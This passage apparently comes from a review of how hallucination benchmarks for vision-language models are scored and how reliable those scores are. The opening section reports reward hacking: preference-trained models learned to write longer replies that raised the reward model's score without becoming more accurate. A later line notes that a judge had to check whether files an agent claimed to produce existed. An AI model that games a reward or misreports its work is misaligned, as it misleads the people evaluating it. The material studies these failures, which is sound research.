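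| Training after the supervised stage | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary preference training | 7 billion | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary preference training | 13 billion | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| With added facts and penalties | 13 billion | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary preference training raised the LLaVA-Bench score by up to seven points but left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, or raising the reward model's score without improving the replies. The model had learned to write longer replies, and the reward model was too weak to detect the hallucinations in them.

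The paper's main remedy was to give the reward model more information. For COCO images, it received five human-written captions, and for some other questions, written explanations of the correct answer. In the paper's illustration, a model describes a restaurant as American fast food, but the added caption identifies it as Mexican, so a reward model that can't read the restaurant's sign can still find the contradiction in the text.

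They also rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and adjusted the reward for length:

adjustment = coefficient × number of tokens / 896

The coefficient was −40 for detailed descriptions, −10 for general questions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. An extra 100 tokens therefore lowered a description's score by about 4.5 points and a general answer's by about 1.1, but raised a reasoning answer's by about 0.3. A one-point lead in the reward model's score corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, so a longer description had to be much better to offset the penalty.

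The comparison doesn't show which remedy helped, because the last row of the table combines them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the full method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs", but this is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. The remedies raised the mean rating from 1.76 to 2.05 (1.8 to 2.1 when rounded) and perhaps limited the damage from longer replies, but the share of replies that contained a hallucination was 67% before and 68% after.

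### Separate verdicts on errors and usefulness

RefoMB, the benchmark from *RLAIF-V*, avoids mixing the two qualities by giving each its own win rate against GPT-4V. These are some of the results that Yu and colleagues report for the 99 instructions in its development split:

| Model | Trustworthiness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM | 44.7% | 18.5% |
| OmniLMM with RLAIF-V training | 58.1% | 28.3% |
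| The same, choosing the best of several replies | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| MiniGemini | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4V | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The best version of OmniLMM beat GPT-4V on trustworthiness in 62.9% of comparisons but won only 30.3% overall. On the 261 instructions of the test split, the figures were 56.9% and 25.2%. The gap was wider than average for creative tasks, such as writing a story about the image, where the figures were 53.5% and 14.1%. Because the trustworthiness verdict is based on counting hallucinations, a reply that makes few claims has an advantage.

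Writing less can't fully explain OmniLMM's improvement, since training and selection also raised its overall win rate from 18.5% to 30.3%. But the ranking depends on the measure used, as MiniGemini is well behind the best OmniLMM on trustworthiness but ahead of it overall. A paper that reported only trustworthiness could describe its model as better than GPT-4V, even though most users would probably still have preferred GPT-4V's replies.

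### Scoring both with a program

In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) measure helpfulness and truthfulness without asking a judge for an overall opinion. Their benchmark, PROVE, has 10,600 questions about images from DOCCI, a collection of images with human-written descriptions that average 136 words.

The researchers first convert each description into a scene graph, a list of facts about the objects in the image, their attributes and their relations. The graphs average about 41 facts. GPT-4o then writes question-answer pairs, each with a short program that looks up the answer in the graph. They discard a question if its program fails or returns a different answer, and also filter out trivial or ambiguous questions.

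To score a reply, a language model breaks it into facts of the same kind. The two scores are:

helpfulness = facts in the correct answer that the reply contains / all facts in the correct answer

truthfulness = facts in the reply that the description or image supports / all facts in the reply

Facts already contained in the question don't count towards helpfulness. One image shows four labradoodle puppies, and the question asks how many puppies there are. The first reply below comes from the paper and the others are invented:

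| Reply | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| There are four labradoodle puppies. | 1/1 | 3/3 |
| There are four poodle puppies. | 1/1 | 2/3 |
| There are puppies. | 0/1 | 1/1 |

The last reply would have a hallucination rate of zero, but its helpfulness score shows that it doesn't answer the question. The long descriptions matter for replies like the first, because a judge told only that the image shows four puppies on a blue rug might mark "labradoodle" as an error.

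Among the 12 models tested, GPT-4o was the most helpful, scoring 57.9% for helpfulness and 85.7% for truthfulness. LLaVA 1.5 7B, a much weaker model, was the most truthful, scoring 50.5% for helpfulness and 87.3% for truthfulness. It led GPT-4o in truthfulness by 2.6 points on requests for a description and 1.0 point on more specific questions, which fits the idea that open-ended requests lead to more errors.

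Prabhu and colleagues describe a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness, but the evidence for a general one is weak. Across 12 models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.1 (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to 0.6), whereas a trade-off should make it negative. It is safer to conclude that helpfulness does not predict truthfulness, so a test needs to measure both.

PROVE's truthfulness scores are also imprecise. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.57, compared with 0.81 for helpfulness. The three AI judges tested for comparison did worse on truthfulness, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.32. On average, PROVE overestimated truthfulness by 11%, while the most and least truthful models were only about five points apart.

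The problem probably arises partly because the program matches facts by similarity of meaning. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA describes the grey bricks at the bottom of a wall as white. The reply gets 78.1 for helpfulness and 86.4 for truthfulness, perhaps because "white bricks" and "grey bricks" are similar phrases.

### Counting what a reply leaves out

The researchers behind OViP, a method that creates preference pairs during training, found that several earlier methods had made descriptions less complete. Liu and colleagues therefore changed how they scored AMBER. They combined precision P, the share of mentioned objects that are really there, with coverage C, the share of labelled objects that the description mentions:

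F1 = 2PC / (P + C)

These are their results for versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B:

| Version | False mentions | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.1% | 50.0% | 65.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.4% | 45.2% | 61.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.1% | 49.8% | 65.8 |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 66.7 |
| HALVA | 5.7% | 52.9% | 67.8 |

OPA-DPO has the fewest false mentions, but its F1 is lower than the original model's because it leaves out more. In one example, it doesn't mention a man in the picture. RLAIF-V removed more than half of the false mentions with almost no loss of coverage, so preference training can reduce errors on this test without making descriptions much less complete. On Object HalBench, however, RLAIF-V's F1 fell from 72.4 to 69.8.

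F1 is also biased, because for these models it favors gains in coverage over gains in precision. Precision is already above 90% for all of them and coverage is around 50%, so one extra point of coverage raises the original model's F1 by about 0.85, while one extra point of precision raises it by only 0.25. HALVA therefore has the highest F1 despite making more false mentions than any other trained version. For a reader who cares mainly about errors, the separate precision and coverage figures are more useful than F1.

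Liu and colleagues also replaced the text-only judge on MMHal-Bench with GPT-4o and added four tests of general visual ability. They combined five hallucination-related scores into one index. The index divides each model's improvement by that of OViP after two rounds of training, so the two-round version scores 10 by definition.

This makes the index hard to use for a neutral comparison. OPA-DPO improved on three of the five tests but scored −5.6 overall. Its F1 on Object HalBench fell by 9.1 points. OViP had gained only 1.8 points on that test, so this one result lowered OPA-DPO's index by 10.3 points.

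According to Liu and colleagues, leaving something out of a caption is a form of hallucination because it amounts to assuming that the thing isn't there. Readers don't usually take a caption that omits a parked car to mean that there isn't one. Omissions can matter as much as errors, but if both are called "hallucination", we can't tell from a hallucination rate whether a model is making errors or leaving things out.

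GAMUT, Meta's benchmark, keeps them apart, because its judge gives different verdicts for omitted and contradicted checks. Each question has about 15 checks. The fourth column below divides the contradicted checks by all the checks that the reply addressed, calculated from the figures that Chen and colleagues published:

| Model | Omitted | Contradicted | Contradicted, of checks addressed | GAMUT score |
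|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.0% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 3.4% | 7.4% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% | 33.0% |

GPT-4o contradicted fewer checks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only because it addressed far fewer of them. It was wrong on a larger share of the checks it did address. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks, both in total and as a share of those it addressed, although it omitted more than Gemini.

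Omission was the most common failure for every model in the study, partly because the checks list what a complete answer should include. A false statement about something not on the list does not lower the score, so GAMUT is better at detecting what a short answer omits than false details in a long one.

### When a model should decline to answer

All these measures of completeness penalize missing information. But if a photograph cuts off the last digits of a phone number, a model that supplies them has invented them, and a good test should reward a model that declines to.

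Many tests score both a wrong answer and a refusal as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. GAMUT's formula penalizes errors more. Adding an uncertain fact to a reply that scores near zero raises the expected score only if the model is at least 67% sure of the fact. The threshold is about 72% for a reply that scores near 60%.

A penalty for errors doesn't show whether a refusal was justified, however. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, address this by mixing answerable questions with altered ones that no longer have a reliable answer. They mask part of a diagram, remove a page from a document, add a contradictory caption or rewrite the question. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 items, about half of them answerable, and reports accuracy separately for each half. The table shows results for the part based on university-level science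 questions:

| System | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, warned about wrong answers | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned about wrong answers | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a second agent checking, warned | 36.3% | 90.1% |

A model that always declines gets a perfect score on the unanswerable questions and zero on the answerable ones. Averaging the two scores would hide this and rank that model above GPT-5 with either prompt. The checking agent caught most of the unanswerable questions but also blocked many good answers. No system in the study exceeded 65% on both sets of questions.

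The warning raised Claude's refusal rate on unanswerable questions by 40 points and lowered its accuracy on the others by only one point. Claude could therefore identify many of the unanswerable questions, but it usually answered them when the warning was absent. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Claude did best when it was obvious that information was missing. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it declined 78.5% of the questions rewritten to ask for something unavailable, but only 26.2% of those where masking or cropping had removed part of the image. With documents, it declined 86.4% of the time when the evidence was missing and 37.6% of the time when a false caption contradicted the evidence.

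MM-AQA detects a refusal by searching the reply for phrases such as "I don't know", but this doesn't show whether the model had a good reason to refuse. For example, when asked about the rider's gender in the motorcycle question from MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image didn't provide enough information. It noted that the motorcycle was parked, but went on to discuss whether the rider might be a man, a woman or non-binary, and never said that there was no rider. A search for refusals would count this as a success, though the reply partly accepts the false premise.

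*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a stricter rule. One AI judge checks whether the reply declines to answer. A second judge is given the image and checks whether the reply correctly identifies the missing evidence. For answerable questions, the second judge compares the reply with a reference answer. A stock refusal therefore earns no credit. MoHoBench, as described in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), similarly scores refusal, the reason given and general helpfulness separately.

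These tests require a clear division between answerable and unanswerable questions, but for blurred text or a distant face, the answer may be only probable. In such cases, researchers can compare risk, the share of answers that are wrong, with coverage, which here means the share of questions attempted. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its risk is 20% at full coverage. If it answers only the 40 it is most confident about and gets two wrong, its risk is 5% at 40% coverage. A second model with a risk of 5% at 80% coverage would be better at telling which questions it can answer, but the two would look equal if researchers compared only their error rates.

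## How repeatable and accurate the scores are

A score is of little use if it changes on a second run, or if people who read the same replies disagree with it. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for both problems in existing hallucination benchmarks, using methods from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests work. They tested 20 versions of nine open models, including LLaVA 1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, on each benchmark.

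### Four checks on a benchmark

Three of the checks use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If S is the list of the models' scores and S′ is a second list for the same models, then:

correlation = Cov(S, S′) / (σ_S × σ_S′)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how the two lists vary together, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely each list is spread. The second list depends on the check:

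- Test-retest reliability: the scores from running the same test again with a different random seed
- Parallel-forms reliability: the scores from a reworded version of the test
- Criterion validity: the scores from people who read the replies and look for anything that contradicts the image

The remaining check, content validity, is a simple proportion. People review a sample of N questions and count those that are clear and have a correct answer key:

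content validity = N_valid / N

The results for existing benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Format | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Content | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| AMBER (questions) | Yes/no | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AMBER (descriptions) | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
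| MMHal-Bench | Open-ended | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open-ended | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

POPE gives almost identical results when the test is repeated but very different ones when its questions are reworded. Rewording MMHal-Bench's questions changes the results no more than repeating the test does. Yan and colleagues attribute MMHal-Bench's lower test-retest figure to the AI judge, GPT-4o in their runs, which sometimes gave similar replies different ratings. The small number of questions probably contributes too, since one changed rating affects the score more with 96 questions than with thousands.

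Test-retest reliability is a correlation, so it isn't affected by changes that shift every model's score equally. If all 20 hallucination rates rose by ten points on the second run, it would still be 1. The figures therefore measure how stable the comparison between models is, and the scores themselves could be less stable.

### Reversed yes/no questions

To make the parallel version of POPE, Yan and colleagues negated the questions so that each correct answer flipped. For example, "Is there a chair in the image?" could become "Is there no chair in the image?" These are the results for four models:

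| Model | Accuracy (original) | Answered "yes" (original) | Accuracy (reversed) | Answered "yes" (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 79.1% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| Otter | 66.1% | 75.9% | 46.1% | 80.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 54.8% | 88.3% | 46.3% | 81.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 54.8% | 20.2% | 49.7% | 18.4% |

Otter and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 mostly answered yes to both the original and reversed questions, while the other two models mostly answered no. Always giving the same answer scores 50%, and all four models scored near that on the reversed questions. This removed most of the differences between their scores, which explains the low correlation.

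Response bias may not be the only cause, because the reversed questions also test whether a model can handle negation. In English, "no" can confirm a negative question, so someone who sees no chair might answer "Is there no chair?" with "No, there isn't." A model that read every image correctly and answered this way would say no to everything and score 50%, much as Qwen-VL did. The 0.36 is therefore good evidence that POPE scores depend on the form of the question, but weaker evidence that the original scores are wrong.

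Models also differ in whether they are biased toward "yes" or "no". *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, a set of paired questions about paired images. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that text models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Researchers therefore can't apply one correction to all models. They can, however, publish each model's share of "yes" answers next to its accuracy.

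The program that determines the model's answers can itself introduce bias. Some programs compare the scores that the model gives to the tokens "yes" and "no" instead of reading its reply. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* shows that this can go wrong with LLaVA 1.5, which always started its answers with a different token, either "Yes" or "No" with a capital letter and a preceding space. On the adversarial questions, comparing the lower-case tokens gave an F1 of 76.1 and an apparent yes rate of 76%. Including the tokens that the model actually used gave an F1 of 82.2 and a yes rate of 45%, although the model's output was the same.

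That 6.1-point difference is larger than the improvement reported in five of the six papers the study surveyed. The papers' starting scores for LLaVA 1.5 ranged from 73.5 to 82.1, and no paper stated how it had read the answers. Differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the range. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the program would make it every time.

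### Reworded requests for a caption

Captioning tests have no yes/no bias, but they depend on how much a model writes. Yan and colleagues changed "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." and measured the share of mentioned objects that were false on AMBER:

| Model | Words (original) | False mentions (original) | Words (reworded) | False mentions (reworded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
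| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XXL) | 105 | 15.1% | 10 | 3.7% |
| InternLM-XComposer | 56 | 10.9% | 23 | 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 | 10.2% | 63 | 12.8% |

InstructBLIP had the highest hallucination rate of the three models with the first prompt but the lowest with the second, because it wrote a tenth as much. Its short captions probably left out the details it was most likely to get wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

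POPE's content validity of 0.84 means that 16% of the sampled questions were faulty. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) got a similar result in *RePOPE* by checking all 500 images and having two people agree on whether each object was visible. Where POPE's answer was yes, 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were debatable. Where it was no, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were debatable. POPE has equal numbers of yes and no questions, so about 15% were faulty overall.

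Most of the faults come from the COCO labels. Annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and missed people in the background. They were also inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the debatable questions and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model's count of missed objects dropped from 254 to about 78, because most of the objects it had been marked down for missing were absent or hard to classify.

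The same problem could have a large effect on MMHal-Bench. If the sample Yan and colleagues reviewed was typical, a content validity of 0.79 means that about 20 of the benchmark's 96 questions have unclear wording or a doubtful answer.

### Agreement with human readers

In the check that gave POPE a criterion validity of 0.96, people judged replies to POPE's own questions. The result means that a program can mark yes/no answers much as a person would, but not that a model with a good POPE score writes accurate descriptions. The program and the people still disagree on some replies, partly because some models add an explanation after "yes" or "no" and the program ignores any errors in it.

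The figures are lower for MMHal-Bench (0.75) and GAVIE (0.79), where an AI judge scores each reply. Yan and colleagues think language models can't yet grade the degree of hallucination as consistently as people do. MMHal-Bench's scale probably also lowers its figure, because its ratings depend on informativeness as well as hallucination, whereas the people looked only for content that contradicted the image. Even a perfect judge would therefore not have matched them exactly. OpenCHAIR has the lowest figure (0.68) because it counts only invented objects, while people also noticed wrong colours, numbers and positions.

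These correlations compare whole models, so they don't conflict with the higher agreement on individual replies that other researchers found for MMHal-Bench. With only 20 models, they are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.46 to 0.90, which includes GAVIE's 0.79. The difference in parallel-forms reliability is more certain, since the intervals for POPE (−0.10 to 0.69) and MMHal-Bench (0.72 to 0.95) don't overlap. But several of the 20 models are closely related, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

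A larger limitation is that most of the models were weak, and they differed greatly in quality. It is easy to put very good and very bad models in the right order, even with an imprecise test. Suppose that the models' true scores have a standard deviation of T and that each measurement adds an independent error with a standard deviation of E. The expected correlation between two measurements is:

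correlation = T² / (T² + E²)

If E is 3 points and the models differ widely, with T at 10 points, the correlation is 100/109, or 0.92. If the models are similar, with T at 3 points, the correlation is only 9/18, or 0.50, even though the test is just as precise.

Newer models often score this close together. In *To See or To Please* (2026), seven of nine models scored over 85% on POPE, and the top six had F1 scores within 3 points of each other. The correlations from *Measuring the Measurers* probably overstate how well these benchmarks can rank such models.

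### HQH, a benchmark built to pass the checks

Yan and colleagues used their findings to design a benchmark, HQH (High-Quality Hallucination Benchmark). It has 4,000 open-ended questions about images from Visual Genome, with 500 on each of eight topics. A language model wrote the questions and answers from the existing annotations, and people removed those that were ambiguous or wrong.

The AI judge does not give a rating. It first decides whether the main answer means the same as the correct one, then counts the false claims in anything else that the model wrote. This produces three numbers:

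- main hallucination rate: replies with a wrong main answer / all replies
- extra hallucinations: false claims in the added commentary / all replies
- overall hallucination rate: replies with a wrong main answer or at least one extra false claim / all replies

Suppose a model answers four questions. The first reply is entirely correct, the second has the right answer but two false claims in its explanation, the third has a wrong answer but no other false claims, and the fourth has a wrong answer and one other false claim. The main rate is 50%, the replies average 0.75 extra hallucinations, and the overall rate is 75%.

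HQH scored 0.998 for test-retest reliability, 0.986 for parallel-forms reliability and 0.956 for criterion validity. The simpler judging task may explain much of the improvement over MMHal-Bench, but HQH also has over 40 times as many questions, which would make its scores more stable under any judging method. Like the MMHal-Bench judge, HQH's judge works from text alone and can miss invented details.

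The published results cover 30 model versions, none more recent than 2024. These are six of them:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Scene | Main rate | Extra per reply | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% | 39.2% | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 30.4% | 31.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% | 0.12 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 32.9% | 22.7% | 36.3% | 32.0% | 0.25 | 40.0% |
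| GLM-4V 9B | 32.7% | 25.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.6% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 44.1% | 0.23 | 48.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 53.6% | 39.0% | 57.9% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 57.4% |

The first three columns divide the main rate by level: objects (existence and number), attributes (colour and action) and scene (spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and text). Most models made the most errors at the scene level and the fewest on attributes. Existence was also difficult, with an average main rate of 54%.

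Counting hallucinations in the commentary changes the models' ranking. Qwen2-VL and GLM-4V gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the lowest overall hallucination rate. MiniGPT-v2 and Shikra accept a tag that marks the prompt as a question. With the tag, MiniGPT-v2's extra hallucinations fell from 0.68 to 0.04 per reply, and its overall rate fell from 76.0% to 62.2%. Its main rate fell less, from 67.5% to 62.2%, so most of the improvement in the overall rate came from leaving out the commentary.

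### How much a score can vary by chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions that its authors could have asked, and another sample would have given a different score. For a hallucination rate p measured on n questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports a 57% hallucination rate for LLaVA 1.5 7B on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/96), or about 10 points, so the rate over many similar questions could plausibly be from 47% to 67%. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 377 questions.

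For a single MMHal-Bench question type, which has only 12 questions, the margin at the same rate is about 28 points. The formula is unreliable for so few questions. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 32% to 81% for seven hallucinations in 12 replies. If a model's scores improve on counting and get worse on comparisons, both changes may therefore be due to chance alone.

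These margins assume that every verdict is correct. Mistakes by the judge and errors in the answer key come on top of them.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually answer the same questions, so a paired test, rather than the margin of error for a single score, is the right way to judge whether one is better. The test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because questions that both get right or both get wrong provide no information about which is better.

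Suppose two models give different results on 20 of the 96 questions. Model A avoids a hallucination where model B has one in 13 cases, and the reverse happens in seven. If the models were equally good, each of these 20 cases would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × [C(20, 13) + C(20, 14) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.26

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. Equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. A would have to win at least 15 of the 20 differing questions to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

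In this example, model A hallucinates on six fewer questions than model B, so its rate is 6.25 points lower. The same gap would be stronger evidence if the models' results differed on only six questions, all in A's favor, because p would then be 0.03. Readers can't tell from the two published rates which case applies, so they need the result for each question or the paired test itself.

This is the exact McNemar test, which *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used to compare AI judges. The paper made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions and applied a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. The same caution applies when testing each of MMHal-Bench's eight question types separately. If two models were equally good and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 34%.

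### When the judge is replaced

A paired test is only fair if the same judge scored both models, and judges don't last. *SHIELD* (2025) had to score LLaVA 1.5 again on MMHal-Bench because OpenAI had deprecated the original version of GPT-4. Other researchers have chosen different replacements. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, and *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) used GPT-4o. Three of these papers give results for LLaVA 1.5 7B:

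| Paper | Judge | Mean rating | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SHIELD* | A newer GPT-4 | 2.21 | 70% |
| *Aligning with Your Own Voice* | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.22 | 57% |
| *ReWEIGH the Evidence* | GPT-4.1 mini | 2.76 | 51% |

The rates differ by up to 19 points for nominally the same model on the same questions. Each team generated its own replies, so differences between the judges may not explain the whole gap. But a new method that reached 55% would look clearly better than the first result and worse than the last.

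Scoring the same replies with different judges isolates the judge's effect. In *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), the average score of one set of text replies fell from 3.36 to 2.48 when GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the judge. *OneDayAgent* (2026) rescored a run of an AI agent after the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, became unavailable. The score fell from 80.4% to 77.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was more likely to check whether files the agent claimed to have produced existed.

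However, a newer judge isn't always stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring and found that strictness changed every time, but not in a consistent direction.

Changing the judge does less harm if the ranking stays the same. In *MiroEval* (2026), a Gemini judge gave six research agents scores 13 to 17 points higher than a GPT judge did but ranked them in the same order. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found 99.6% agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges of stored answers to cybersecurity tests.

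On MMHal-Bench, the order of models can change with the judge. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) scored several models with the original text-only GPT-4 and again with GPT-4o, which also received the image. Preference training lowered the rating of one version of LLaVA 1.6 from 2.95 to 2.83 with the first judge but raised it from 2.75 to 3.10 with the second. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so chance could explain either change.

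Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new judge can differ from the old one. In this invented example, the old judge gave three replies scores of 2, 3 and 4:

| What changes | New scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 3, 4, 5 | Adjust the old scores |
| Order | 3, 2, 4 | Score the old replies again |
| Resolution | 4, 4, 4 | Don't use the new judge |

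Zhang and Yang tested three changes of judge version on a fixed set of research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. The difference was mostly a uniform shift in scores, yet 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals. The average score alone would not have revealed this failure. They recommend running about 200 trial judgements on examples of known quality before using a new judge to score anything important.

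Naming the exact version of a judge helps, but it may not be enough when a company runs the model. In *Score change*, a forum post about MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, jh-parking reported that the same LLaVA 1.5 replies scored 31.1 at first and about 28.3 a few weeks later. The response to the post attributed the drop to Microsoft's hosted copy of GPT-4, whose version name had not changed. Researchers can avoid such changes by using a judge with downloadable weights. If they also publish the models' replies, others can score them again with any later judge.
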